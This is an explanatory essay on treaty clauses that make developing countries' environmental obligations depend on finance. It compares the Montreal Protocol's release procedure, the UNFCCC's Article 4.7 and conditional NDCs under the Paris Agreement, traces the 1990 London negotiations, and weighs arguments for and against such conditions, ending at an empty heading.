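# Making developing-country obligations depend on finance in environmental treaties

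## What the ozone and climate treaties say about finance and developing-country duties

Several environmental treaties make developing countries' obligations depend on whether richer countries deliver money and technology. This addresses a problem common to treaties on global harms. Such treaties need developing countries to join, because their factories, farms and power stations will account for a growing share of the damage. But those countries have done little to cause the harm so far, and complying would be expensive for them. Richer countries can offer to pay, but a government that joins because of that offer still takes a risk, since it accepts its duties when it joins and the money comes later, if it comes at all.

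The *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC)* (1992) noted in its preamble that developed countries accounted for the largest share of past and current greenhouse gas emissions, and that emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, wrote of "eroding trust in international climate cooperation" amid long-standing disputes over climate finance. Pakistan's prime minister said inadequate international finance had severely hampered the country's plan to adapt to climate change, Dawn reported.

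Most of the experience with this kind of bargain comes from three treaties. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, at first mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. Its parties have tightened and extended it many times. In 2016, at Kigali, they added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced the earlier chemicals but are potent greenhouse gases.

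Governments adopted the UNFCCC in May 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994. Depledge (2019), in *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*, describes it as a framework treaty whose drafters knew it would not solve climate change by itself and expected later agreements to build on it. Under one of these, the Paris Agreement of December 2015, each country writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and renews it every five years. By the end of 2025, 128 parties with about 78% of global emissions had submitted plans for the latest round, according to the UN's development agency (UNDP, 2026).

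### Two kinds of condition

People use the word "conditionality" for two opposite arrangements. In most writing on foreign aid, it means a donor-side condition, where the donor pays only if the recipient first does something, such as reforming its budget or protecting a forest. Article 5(2) of the Paris Agreement, for example, encourages "results-based payments" for reducing deforestation. The other arrangement is a recipient-side condition, where a country's duty or pledge depends on finance reaching it.

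A donor-side condition puts the risk on the recipient, which acts first and may never receive the money. Under a recipient-side condition, the donor bears the risk because it must pay first, or at least be seen to pay, and may get little in return. Both differ from a side payment, the economists' term for a transfer that makes joining an agreement worthwhile for a country that would otherwise lose by it. Rich countries could make side payments without attaching a condition to anyone's duties, whereas under a recipient-side condition a failure to pay has some bearing on what the recipient is obliged to do.

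Supporters credit the link between finance and developing-country duties with bringing developing countries into the treaties. Critics see it as a standing excuse for inaction, and others value it as leverage over the countries that promised to pay. Its effect depends largely on the wording, which differs considerably between the three treaties.

### The Montreal Protocol

UNEP's *Article 5*, the official text of the Protocol's rules for developing countries, begins by allowing them a ten-year delay. Biniaz (2017), for many years the lead climate lawyer at the US State Department, points out in *I Beg to Differ* that to qualify, a country must be a developing country and must consume less than 0.3 kilograms per person per year of the CFCs and halons (related fire-fighting gases) in the Protocol's first list of chemicals. The parties have adopted a list of the countries that count as developing,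 and the consumption test is simple arithmetic. A country that meets both requirements is an Article 5 party.

During the grace period, an Article 5 party could not let its consumption of those chemicals rise above the same 0.3 kilograms per person. The ten-year delay was counted from the schedule the parties agreed in London in June 1990. Developed countries later had to stop consuming CFCs by the start of 1996, except for essential uses, but the delay for developing countries was still counted from the London schedule.

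The parties wrote separate timetables for newer chemicals. For hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an interim replacement for CFCs, each Article 5 party had to freeze its consumption in 2013 at the average of its 2009 and 2010 levels. The limit fell to 65% of that baseline in 2020 and 32.5% in 2025, and it falls to zero in 2030, with a small allowance until 2040 for uses such as servicing existing equipment. Most Article 5 parties froze their use of HFCs in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. A group that includes India, Pakistan and several Gulf states has until 2028 to freeze its use and until 2047 to cut it by 85%.

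The Protocol is almost as exact about the money. Article 10 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to run a financial mechanism that meets "all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 parties. An incremental cost is the extra expense of complying, beyond what the country would have spent anyway, such as a refrigerator maker's cost of redesigning its products and refitting its production line for a different gas. The core of the mechanism is the Multilateral Fund, which the parties agreed to create in 1990. Countries outside the Article 5 group pay into it according to the UN's scale of assessments, in addition to their other transfers to Article 5 countries. The word "agreed" limits what the Fund covers, because the parties together decide which categories of cost count. An Executive Committee with balanced membership from both groups oversees the Fund's spending. The preamble describes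 the size of the funds needed as "predictable", a description that would not have fit climate change.

Article 5(5) links the duties to finance. The parties added it in London as part of the deal that created the Fund. Under it, both developing the capacity of Article 5 parties to comply with the control measures and their actual compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" under Article 10 and of technology transfer under Article 10A. The Kigali amendment extended this provision to HFCs. Lawyers dispute whether it creates a right to stop complying or only describes what is likely to happen.

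The paragraphs after Article 5(5) matter more in practice, because they set out what a country must do if it thinks the money has fallen short. Suppose that in 2028 an Article 5 party sees that it will miss its first HFC cut, due in 2029, because the Fund has not paid for the projects it needs. Under Article 5(6), it may notify the Protocol's Secretariat in writing at any time. It must state that it has taken "all practicable steps" and still cannot carry out the obligation because of inadequate finance or technology transfer. A country that has done nothing at home therefore has a weak case, even if the Fund is short of money. The Secretariat immediately forwards the notice to all parties. At their next meeting, they must give "due recognition" to Article 5(5) and decide on "appropriate action". The Protocol does not define "appropriate action", but presumably the parties could find more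 money, allow more time, or reject the complaint.

Article 5(7) bars anyone from invoking the Protocol's non-compliance procedure against the notifying country between the notice and the meeting that is to decide the matter. An Implementation Committee runs this procedure, which deals with parties that miss their obligations. The pause begins automatically, without any check on whether the complaint is fair, so a country could in principle submit a weak one to delay the procedure. The delay would be short, because the parties have met about once a year and a longer pause requires a decision by the meeting. The pause applies only to the non-compliance procedure, and the text does not say that the obligation itself ends.

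Article 5(9) applies the voting rule of Article 10 to these decisions. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of the Article 5 parties (the developing countries) and a majority of the others (the donors). Excusing a developing country or formally dismissing its complaint therefore requires support from both groups. On a plain reading, though, a deadlock favours the donors, because the pause ends with the meeting unless the parties vote to prolong it, and the complaining country is then exposed again.

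These steps, from the notice to the decision, make up the Protocol's release procedure. The name is convenient but slightly misleading, because a country that starts the procedure is not guaranteed release.

Article 5(8) required a meeting of the parties to review the situation of the Article 5 parties as a group by 1995, including whether finance and technology were reaching them, and to adopt any changes to their timetable that it thought necessary. The results appear in a later paragraph, 5(8 bis), which confirmed the ten-year delay measured from the London schedule. The review gave developing countries a scheduled opportunity, early in the life of the Fund, to argue that the money was not coming and that their deadlines should move.

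### The climate convention

According to Depledge, the UNFCCC's negotiators followed the ozone treaty's precedents on some points and deliberately departed from them on others. The recipient-side condition shows both, since the UNFCCC has a sentence that closely resembles the ozone treaty's Article 5(5) but nothing that resembles the paragraphs after it.

Article 4.1(b) of the UNFCCC requires all parties, including developing countries, to formulate, carry out and regularly update national programmes with measures to limit climate change, but it sets no emissions limit and no deadline for reducing emissions.

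Article 4.3 places the finance duty on the parties listed in Annex II, which now contains 23 developed countries and the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. They must provide "new and additional" money for two purposes. They owe the agreed full costs of the reports that developing countries have to file on their emissions and policies. They also owe the agreed full incremental costs of the measures that developing countries take under Article 4.1, but only where the developing country and the body that runs the convention's financial mechanism have agreed on the measure. They must take into account the need for "adequacy and predictability" in the flow of funds, but the article sets neither a sum nor a formula for dividing one. Under the Protocol, by contrast, the parties set a budget for the Fund in each period and fix each contributor's percentage.

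Under Article 4.7 of the climate convention, the extent to which developing countries will effectively implement their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties" of their own commitments on finance and technology. Developing countries fought for this wording to gain leverage over donors. It is more pointed than the Montreal Protocol's version in one respect, because it names who has to perform. The phrase "the extent to which" also makes the link a matter of degree. It suggests that half the money might produce half the action, with no point at which the duty ends.

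The second half of the same sentence has no counterpart in the Protocol. Under it, implementation will also take fully into account that economic and social development and the eradication of poverty are the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries. This clause applies whether or not donors pay. A developing country could receive all the money it had asked for and still cite the clause to explain why it had closed no coal plants. That makes it hard to read Article 4.7 as a simple exchange of money for action.

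The convention provides no way to apply Article 4.7 to a particular case. It has no equivalent of the written notice, the test of practicable steps, the pause or the vote. In Article 13 the parties agreed only to consider setting up a "multilateral consultative process" for questions about implementation, open to countries that ask for it. Under Article 14, disputes go to negotiation and, after twelve months, to a conciliation commission whose award is a recommendation. A developing country can therefore say that the finance is inadequate and a donor can deny it, but unless both have accepted compulsory settlement in advance, nobody can settle the matter between them.

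Article 12.5 of the climate convention makes one deadline depend explicitly on finance. A developing country must submit its first report within three years of the convention's entry into force for it, "or of the availability of financial resources" under Article 4.3. The least developed countries may report when they choose. The duty is small, but its clear deadline and trigger show that the drafters evidently could write a precise financial condition when they wanted one.

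### The Paris Agreement

Pickering, Pauw and colleagues (2019) observe in *Conditions (and risks) attached* that only developed countries took on binding commitments under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, whereas the Paris Agreement requires both developed and developing countries to put forward contributions. The Paris Agreement also uses softer language on support.

Three provisions of the Paris Agreement address the link between support and developing countries' action. Under Article 3, all parties are to undertake ambitious efforts that progress over time, "while recognizing the need to support developing country Parties" in implementing the agreement. Article 4(5) uses firmer language. Support "shall be provided" to developing countries for their work on emissions, and the parties recognise that more support "will allow for higher ambition". This wording treats money as a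 way to get more action but does not make action depend on it, and it omits the phrase "will depend on" from Article 4(7) of the convention. Article 9 requires developed countries to provide finance in continuation of their existing obligations under the convention and encourages others to contribute voluntarily.

It is less clear than it was under the convention which countries count as developed. Biniaz explains that the negotiators deliberately moved away from the convention's annexes, and a proposal to define "developed" and "developing" by those lists failed. She also reads the finance commitment in Article 9 as collective, which makes it harder to say that any single country has broken it.

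The Paris Agreement's articles on contributions, finance, reporting and compliance neither provide for conditional contributions nor use the word "conditional". Article 4(2) requires each party to prepare and maintain contributions "that it intends to achieve" and to pursue domestic measures towards them, but does not require it to meet its target. Countries themselves developed the practice of dividing a nationally determined contribution (NDC) into an unconditional part, which they promise to carry out regardless, and a conditional part, which they promise to carry out only with outside support.

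Pauw, Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*, reviewed all 168 NDCs that existed at the time and found that most developing countries had made their contributions conditional on finance, technology or help with building capacity. The conditions were often poorly defined. The UNFCCC secretariat now accounts for unconditional NDCs and "conditional elements" separately when it projects emissions. *The new NDCs for 2035*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, projects that the new plans would cut global emissions by 8–9% between 2019 and 2035 if countries carry out only the unconditional parts, and by 11–12% if they carry out everything.

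*Bangladesh's Third Nationally Determined Contribution (NDC 3.0)*, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change in September 2025, is a typical two-part NDC with unusually clear figures. The government puts the country's share of world emissions at less than 0.5%. It expects emissions to grow from 252 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent in 2022 to 418 million in 2035 if it takes no new measures, and it calculates its promised cuts against the 2035 figure.

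| Bangladesh, 2035 | Cut in emissions (million tonnes) | Cut against the no-new-measures projection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 26.74 | 6.39% | $25.95 billion |
| Conditional on support | 58.23 | 13.92% | $90.23 billion |
| Both together | 84.97 | 20.31% | $116.18 billion |

More than two-thirds of Bangladesh's promised cut depends on help from other countries. This conditional part costs about $1.5 billion per million tonnes, compared with just under $1 billion for the unconditional part, so Bangladesh plans to pay for the cheaper reductions and asks for help with the rest. Even if it made both cuts in full, its emissions in 2035 would be about a third higher than in 2022. Pakistan uses the same structure on a larger scale. In *Pakistan's Third Nationally Determined Contribution (NDC 3.0)* (2025), it offers to cut projected emissions by 17% unconditionally and by a further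 33% with international support, and estimates that this would require $565.7 billion in investment.

If the $90 billion does not arrive, Bangladesh can leave the conditional part undone without breaking its own plan. No body under the Paris Agreement is responsible for deciding whether the support was enough. Developed countries must report the finance they provide, and experts review those reports. The agreement says developing countries "should" report the support they needed and received, which is weaker wording than the "shall" that applies to developed countries. The global stocktake, which the parties hold every five years, covers support as well as emissions but assesses only collective progress. The agreement's compliance committee must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way.

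| | Montreal Protocol | UNFCCC | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether finance is adequate? | The meeting of the parties, after a written notice; a vote needs two-thirds, with a majority of both developing and developed countries | No designated body; each side makes its own claim | No designated body for a single country; the stocktake looks at support collectively |
| What follows if it is not? | The parties decide on "appropriate action"; the non-compliance procedure pauses until that meeting | Developing countries can be expected to implement less, with no set procedure or limit | The treaty sets no consequence; under its own NDC a country may leave the conditional part undone |
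| Does the duty have a number and a date? | Yes, for each group of chemicals: HCFC consumption, for example, must reach zero from 2030, with a small allowance | No for emissions; the first report has a deadline that can wait for finance | A new NDC is due every five years; each country chooses its own target |

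## The case that the promise of payment brought developing countries in

The parties to the Montreal Protocol wrote its finance condition at a meeting in London in June 1990, where much of the concern was about countries that had not joined. Only 26 of the about 130 countries that could have claimed the treaty's special terms for developing countries were members, according to Rajan (1994), in *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues*. India and China had not joined.

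One view is that the promise of payment brought developing countries into the treaty. A country that gives up CFCs bears the whole cost but gets only a small share of the benefit, because the ozone layer protects everyone. A poor country with a growing refrigerator industry therefore does better outside the treaty unless someone pays it to make up the difference. On this view, joining made sense because payment was promised and because the condition tying obligations to finance protected these countries if the money did not come.

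Several people involved in the negotiations argued that developing countries' participation depended on what they were offered. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), reminded ministers in London that two of the industrialising countries still outside the Protocol had over a third of the world's population. Unless the parties agreed on incentives for such countries, Tolba said, "there could be no meaningful Protocol", according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). A speaker in a UN General Assembly committee had already warned that developing countries' participation "would not happen without guarantees of technology transfer", according to a United Nations record. *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (Gallagher, 1992) described the new financial mechanism as designed to encourage "widespread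 and effective participation". India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told a newspaper soon after the meeting that India had agreed to sign "because the developed countries agreed to all our conditions".

### India and China outside the treaty

India had sent only an observer to Montreal in 1987, and according to Rajan, its government took more than a year to form a policy. Indian industry made about 7,000 tons of CFCs in 1989 and had the capacity to make 15,000. Around 80% of the CFCs went into refrigeration and air-conditioning, and India had begun to export refrigerators. By Tolba's figures, the countries already in the treaty accounted for over 90% of world production and consumption, so the danger was that the others would build new CFC capacity. Early in 1990, European officials raised press reports that an Indian firm had won a contract to build a CFC plant in Iraq. The Indian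 delegates, who had not known about the deal, replied that it showed how urgent it was to reach an accommodation.

India first set out its terms in public in March 1989, at a conference in London. Its environment minister, Z.A. Ansari, called the Protocol's provisions on technical assistance "delightfully vague" and asked for a global fund. He rejected the idea that this was charity and appealed to the polluter-pays principle. China took a similar position and wanted technology free of charge. In June 1989 the Indian government and the country's CFC producers and users estimated that switching from CFCs would cost $2 billion, with $1.2 billion for redesigning plants and making substitutes and the rest for ten years of running costs.

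At a working group in Nairobi later that year, India proposed freeing developing countries from all limits on their CFC consumption, with a review by 1999. Nobody supported this, not even the other developing countries, which thought the scientific evidence was too strong. The developing countries did agree to reject the faster phase-out that richer countries wanted unless money and technology came with it. By November they had a joint proposal that made their compliance depend on both, which was a more moderate demand than the exemption India had sought.

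Over the following winter the two sides came close to agreeing on funding. A study for UNEP suggested that complying would cost developing countries at least $2 billion in total. By early March 1990 negotiators had agreed in principle that a fund should cover developing countries' agreed incremental costs and that contributions should be additional to existing aid. In April India brought together 18 developing countries, including China, in New Delhi to settle a common position. According to the chairman's summary, implementation was "contingent on" access to substitutes and technologies on non-commercial terms, and developing countries' implementation "may lag behind the schedule" if the Protocol did not assure that access. This threat to comply late was milder than a threat to stay out of the Protocol, but some of the countries at the meeting had already joined and could hardly have threatened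 to stay out.

### The American objection

In May 1990, at the last working group before the London meeting, the United States rejected the emerging agreement. It wanted any financial mechanism to operate within the World Bank and use the Bank's existing resources, with no additional money from donors. Rajan reports that the Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department had favoured the international consensus and that the White House overruled them. Influential officials feared that a separate fund for ozone would lead to similar demands over global warming.

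The sums were hardly large enough to explain the resistance. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) included a scale of contributions with an American share of 25%, which comes to about $40 million over three years for the fund that the parties eventually approved. Other donors worried about precedent too. Most of them had wanted every country to contribute something, apparently because a fund paid for by rich countries alone looked like compensation for damage, which developing countries could demand in other negotiations.

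The United States held this position for about a month. Politicians from both parties, the press and CFC manufacturers all thought the fund was a small price to pay for developing countries' cooperation, and Margaret Thatcher, then Britain's prime minister, appealed personally to President Bush. The administration gave way shortly before the London meeting. At the meeting, it still argued for voluntary contributions and for votes weighted towards the largest donors, but the other countries quickly refused both. It did get its reservation about precedent into the treaty. The final paragraph of the new Article 10 says the financial mechanism is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues.

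### The argument over "subject to"

Once the fund was largely agreed, the hardest remaining question was technology. Developing countries wanted a guarantee that they would get the means to make CFC substitutes, so that they would not have to buy them from the companies that had sold the world CFCs. Richer countries answered that private firms owned the technology and that governments could not force them to part with it. India, China and Malaysia then insisted that their obligations be conditional on the transfer, which the richer countries also resisted because they thought it would open a legal loophole. According to Rajan, developing countries replied that if rich governments could plead constraints on transferring technology, they should recognise poor governments' constraints on complying. Gandhi told patent holders that if they kept holding on to their patents, "you may not have a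 world you need patents for".

The working papers show how the wording changed. In the developing countries' own text, included in UNEP's *Report of the First Session of the Third Meeting* (14 March 1990), the obligation to comply was "subject to" technology transfer and financial assistance. Tolba adopted this wording in a proposal of 24 May, and his office revised the paper five times before the end of June, according to UNEP's list of the meeting's documents. UNEP's *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Technical Co-operation* (19 June 1990) replaced "financial assistance" with "financial co-operation" but kept the obligation conditional.

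The first important change came on 25 June, when UNEP's *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990) made "the fulfillment of the obligations" subject to finance, instead of the obligation itself. Under the earlier wording, a country that received no money arguably had no obligation, whereas the new wording left it with the obligation and an explanation for not meeting it. A second version, which UNEP issued the same day, gave any party the right to ask a meeting of the parties to review whether the finance had come.

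By 28 June the clause had moved into Article 5. UNEP printed it with competing phrases in square brackets, which usually mark wording that negotiators have not agreed on. This version also contained nearly all of the release procedure. Ministers settled the text on 29 June, the last day of the conference.

| Draft (1990) | What depends on finance and technology | Linking words | What a country can do if they fall short |
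|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | The obligation to comply | "subject to" | Nothing specific; a general review in 1999 |
| 24 May and 19 June | The obligation to comply | "subject to" | Nothing specific |
| 25 June, first version | Fulfilment of the obligations | "subject to" | Nothing specific |
| 25 June, second version | Fulfilment of the obligations | "subject to" | Ask a meeting of the parties for a review |
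| 28 June | Either the capability to fulfil the obligations or their fulfilment | Either "be subject to" or "depend upon" | Give written notice, which pauses the non-compliance procedure until the parties decide |
| 29 June, adopted | Both developing the capacity to comply and actual compliance | "depend upon" | As on 28 June, plus a general review by 1995 |

Developing countries lost "subject to", the phrase lawyers would most readily have read as a legal condition. They kept a reference to actual compliance, not just to their capacity to comply, and gained a procedure that their own March draft had lacked. The papers do not record what each side traded, but the procedure grew as the wording softened, which suggests that developing countries accepted the softer wording partly in return for it. The procedure also fits both sides' stated concerns, since it gives a country a place to bring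 its complaint and gives donors a vote on the response.

Richer countries promised to take "every practicable step" to ensure that technology was transferred on "fair and most favourable conditions", which was well short of a guarantee. Even so, the Indian government, whose stand was that implementation would depend on adequate finance and technology, told parliament in August that this had been "largely accepted", according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions*, the record of India's upper house.

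### The sums and the announcements

The parties set up an interim fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993. They agreed to add $80 million if more developing countries joined, with India and China chiefly in mind. In UNEP's *Remaining Issues to Be Addressed at the Fourth Meeting* (1990), Tolba had recommended that donors contribute according to their 1986 CFC consumption, as developing countries wanted. The parties chose the UN's general scale of assessments instead. Thatcher also tied part of Britain's contribution to participation, offering at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

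An Indian member of parliament asked in August 1990 whether the fund had set aside $40 million each for India and China. The government replied that it had earmarked nothing for any country, according to the Rajya Sabha record.

The interim fund was small compared with the expected costs. A study presented to negotiators early in 1990 had put the extra cost of complying with a stronger Protocol at $1.2 billion for India alone, several times the whole fund. Much of that spending would fall after 1993, and for those years Article 10 provided for a continuing mechanism without naming a sum. In London, one country outside the treaty said it would seriously consider joining, but pointed out that the financial arrangement was temporary and that agreement on technology transfer was not yet certain. The best reason to think that the condition mattered is probably that India and China had firm figures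 for only three years of a much longer transition, and the condition gave them some protection for the rest.

When the parties adopted the amendments on 29 June, Gandhi said that the new text met many of developing countries' concerns and that she would recommend it to her government. China's representative also promised to recommend ratification. Neither statement was binding, and in August the Indian government told parliament that it had not yet made a final decision. China acceded in June 1991, and the fund grew by $40 million as a result. More than 70 countries were parties by the time of the Nairobi meeting that month, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament. India ratified the amended Protocol on 19 June 1992, almost two years after the London meeting, and it took effect for India that September.

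### Why payment alone may not be enough

Developing countries had won most of what they wanted on the fund before ministers met, yet they kept fighting for the condition until the last day. A simple calculation with invented figures shows why a government might do that.

Suppose that limiting its own ozone-depleting substances would cost a country 100 and bring it benefits worth 20, through less damage to the ozone layer above it. Without payment, it would lose 80 by joining, so it stays out. Donors then promise it 90. If the country is certain that the money will come, joining is worth 20 − 100 + 90 = 10, and it joins. This is an ordinary side payment, and the country's obligations do not need to be conditional on finance.

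Now suppose the country thinks there is only a 70% chance that the money will come. The promise of 90 is then worth 63 on average. If the country's duty is unconditional, it has to spend the 100 whether or not donors pay, and its expected result is

20 − 100 + 63 = −17.

It stays out. If non-payment releases it from the duty, there are two possible outcomes. With a 70% chance the donors pay and the country gains 10, and with a 30% chance they do not pay, it does nothing and it gains nothing. Its expected result is

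0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7,

and it joins. The donors have promised the same sum with the same reliability in both cases. The difference of 24 comes entirely from removing a 30% chance of losing 80.

Without a condition, donors could have won the country over only by convincing it that the chance of payment was at least 89%, or by promising more than 114, which is more than the entire cost of complying. A donor that cannot bind its future parliaments may find it easier to accept a condition than to do either.

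The result rests on several assumptions, the most important being that the country learns whether it will be paid before it bears the cost. This is rarely true of industrial conversion, because a firm may have to order equipment and retrain staff while a grant is still under discussion. If the country must spend 30 before it learns that no money is coming, and gets no benefit from that spending, its expected result falls from 7 to −2 and it stays out. In this example, the condition no longer brings the country in once it must risk more than about 23 in advance. A fund that pays for projects early can therefore give countries some of the protection that a condition is meant to provide.

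The example also assumes that release is certain, but under the Protocol the other parties decide what to do about a complaint. A country that expected them to reject its complaint would be back at −17. With these numbers, joining makes sense only if the country believes it has at least a 71% chance of being released if it isn't paid. That helps explain why delegates spent the last days of the negotiations debating "subject to" versus "depend upon", and why it might have been worth conceding on the wording to get a written procedure.

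The example's other simplifications matter less for the logic but could change the answer. It assumes that donors pay in full or not at all, and that the condition does not change the chance that they pay. The country weighs possible losses and gains of the same size equally, although a cautious finance ministry would probably fear the loss more and so value the condition more highly. The example also assumes that staying out costs nothing. If the Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members would have cost the country more than 17, it would have joined even on unconditional terms.

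### The money or the condition

The evidence that money mattered is strong. India asked for a fund from the start, calculated what it needed and recommended joining once the fund existed. Rajan thinks India would probably have joined even if it had been required to contribute to the fund, since it stood to receive far more than it would pay in.

There is less evidence that the condition brought countries in. The best evidence is that India was still refusing to sign in late June, after the American reversal had removed the main threat to the fund. But the dispute holding up agreement was over technology, and developing countries pressed for the condition partly because they could not get the guarantee they preferred. Governments also tend to overstate what they would refuse during negotiations. India settled for softer wording than it had demanded, so its insistence on a strict condition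 was at least partly a bargaining position.

The 26 developing countries that were already members had joined without a fund or a condition, although none had an industry or a population like China's. Gandhi herself gave another reason for signing when she said soon after London that India could not have afforded to stay out for long and might later have been "forced to sign it without any concessions". Rajan takes this as a reference to the trade restrictions.

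The fund and the condition were also adopted together, in a single set of amendments, so no country had to decide whether to accept the money without the condition. Those who credit the condition with bringing in India and China therefore have to show that both would have refused to join if offered the fund without the condition, not just that they would have stayed out without the money.

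## The case that the condition gave recipients a standing excuse

A condition that protects a country when donors fail to pay can also protect it after they have paid, because its government can still say that the grants were too small or came too late for it to meet its deadline. Critics of the recipient-side condition argue that governments can always make this claim and that outsiders can rarely disprove it. This can do harm even when governments act in good faith. A finance minister who has to choose between refitting a refrigerator factory and equipping a hospital will put off the factory if the delay has no consequences.

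Williams makes the harshest version of this argument in *Ozone Depletion, Developing Countries and Human Rights*, saying that treaties like the Montreal Protocol gave developing nations "virtual carte blanche" to pollute at the expense of countries that complied. He objected to special treatment as a whole, including the ten-year delay, and wanted to replace these "carrot regimes" with an "environmental policy stick". Meadows (1990), an environmental scientist, wrote during the ozone talks that developing countries had "discovered the power of environmental blackmail", although she thought rich countries should pay anyway because the price was low and the need was real.

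Scholars of the Paris Agreement put it more gently. Pauw and colleagues asked in their title whether conditional pledges were a "foothold for equity or Achilles heel", and the research network Climate Strategies published their warning that such pledges put the agreement's goals "at greater risk". They worried about vague conditions and missing money, and did not accuse anyone of cheating. In *5 ways countries stymie climate negotiations without actually saying 'no'*, published by Eco-Business as the COP31 climate conference opened in November 2026, researchers warned that countries can obstruct talks by "using funding disputes, weakened commitments and procedural tactics", which donors can do as easily as recipients.

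### What donors feared in 1990

Donor governments worried more about how much they would have to pay than about false excuses. Duval (1999) reports in *The Future of the Montreal Protocol* that they feared the Multilateral Fund would become an "open pocketbook". At the London meeting, several also said that developing countries were using the environment as a pretext for redistributing wealth globally.

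Donors had some reason to worry about the cost. The head of UNEP put the total for developing countries at $2 billion to $10 billion or more over 10 to 18 years, according to Gallagher. Donors asked for more studies before they would commit, which many developing countries saw as a delaying tactic. The president of the World Bank, Barber Conable, estimated that a new body funding all kinds of environmental programmes might need up to $400 million a year, the Roanoke Times (1990) reported. That was several times what the ozone fund would have to spend.

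So donors tried to keep ozone a special case. When the White House dropped its opposition in June 1990, it accepted a fund only in a "nonprecedential framework", according to a statement kept by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990). The statement said any such fund would need good evidence of what caused the problem, good evidence that the remedy would work, and costs that were "reasonable and predictable". Gallagher reads similar wording in the Protocol's amended preamble as an attempt to set ozone apart from global warming.

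The fund's voting rules set another precedent by giving recipients the same power over it as donors, which *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* calls "almost revolutionary" in relations between rich and poor countries. But the same rules let a majority of donors block any budget they disliked, so donors could limit what they spent on ozone. A recipient could then always say that donors had set the limit too low.

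### No agreed amount

Neither the Montreal Protocol nor the climate convention specifies how much finance is enough. A draft study for Britain's aid ministry, cited by Gallagher, put the extra cost for India alone at $1 billion between 1990 and 2010. A study for UNEP suggested that a worldwide fund would need $240–300 million for its first three years. The parties approved $160 million, and even the extra sum for new members would have raised the fund only to the bottom of that range. A government could therefore have cited the UNEP study to argue from the start that the fund was too small.

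In January 1990, UNEP advised that "uncertainties as to the total cost should not delay the creation of a mechanism". This was sensible, since a firm figure might have taken years, but it put off the question of how much funding would be enough. The two largest recipients both later used that question. India threatened in 1994 to leave the Protocol over unpaid contributions, and China said in 1996 that it could not comply without more money.

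Donors and recipients can even disagree about money that has arrived. Contributions were supposed to come on top of existing aid, but officials preparing Thatcher for the London meeting wrote that Britain would fund its share from the aid programme and that "we cannot say it is additional" (Slocock, 1990). Britain could count that money as a contribution to the ozone fund, and a recipient could say it would have received the money as aid anyway.

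The problem is worse for climate finance, where the needs are far larger. The Center for Global Development's *Implementing Climate Finance Goals* (2026) urges the UN climate body to provide "greater clarity on collective goals", more than thirty years after the convention promised adequate funds. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that public climate finance pledged to developing countries fell by more than 70% in 2026. Many governments that complain of a shortfall after such a year will be telling the truth, but a government that could have acted without the money can make the same complaint just as convincingly.

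### Inability and unwillingness look alike

The early record on reporting shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. All parties to the Montreal Protocol had to report how much of each chemical they produced and traded. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that 51 developing countries were late with their baseline figures by 1994. In 1993 the Implementation Committee had asked nine persistently late parties to explain themselves at a meeting. Six came, and five parties brought the missing figures or sent them shortly beforehand.

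Mauritania held out longer, and it looked much like a country that had nobody to count its CFC imports. Then the committee recommended taking away its status as an Article 5 party, which would have ended its funding, and Mauritania submitted the figures within days.

The same record also includes evidence against the critics. Some late countries described real bureaucratic problems, and Victor concluded that grants for collecting data improved reporting far more than the committee's questions did. Much of the apparent reluctance to report was therefore probably an inability to do so.

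No one checked the figures closely either. The Secretariat asked countries about numbers that looked odd, but by the end of 1995 no party had formally challenged another's data. That year Kuwait and Lebanon both appeared to use too much per person to qualify for Article 5 treatment. Kuwait said its figure for halons contained a typing error, and Lebanon disputed the UN's estimate of its population. Both kept their status. Both may well have been right, but in Lebanon's case the committee's rule was to use the country's own population figure.

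For some chemicals, the meaning of "unable" is unclear. Farmers use methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, on valuable export crops, and no single substitute works for every crop and soil. Duval quotes a trade journal's report that developing countries were "highly reluctant to abandon its use unless substantial funds are forthcoming". Such a country could stop using the chemical if it accepted the loss of income. Duval, who was sympathetic to developing countries, thought they could use the release procedure if the alternatives were uneconomic or if the phase-out threatened food supplies. That reading extends a clause about missing finance to almost any burdensome duty.

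### Promising little without support

When a country writes its own target, it can also decide how much of it to make conditional on foreign money. Suppose a country would cut its emissions to 20% below its projection even without help. If it promises all 20% unconditionally, donors can pay only for cuts beyond that. If it promises only 10%, it can also ask donors to pay for the next ten percentage points, which it would have cut anyway.

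Pickering and colleagues report that Indonesia promised to cut emissions by 29% unconditionally and by up to 41% with support. An outsider cannot tell from those two numbers whether Indonesia could have managed 35% alone. Pickering and colleagues propose that most countries' plans should have an unconditional core that includes measures that cost nothing or save money. The 2018 rulebook for the Paris Agreement did not deal with the question.

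The Montreal Protocol leaves less room for this because it sets the limits by formula, but it did not remove the temptation entirely. Duval explains that an Article 5 party's limit for the original chemicals depended on its average consumption in 1995–1997, up to the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person. A country below the ceiling could raise its limit by using more CFCs in those three years.

### Putting off cheap action

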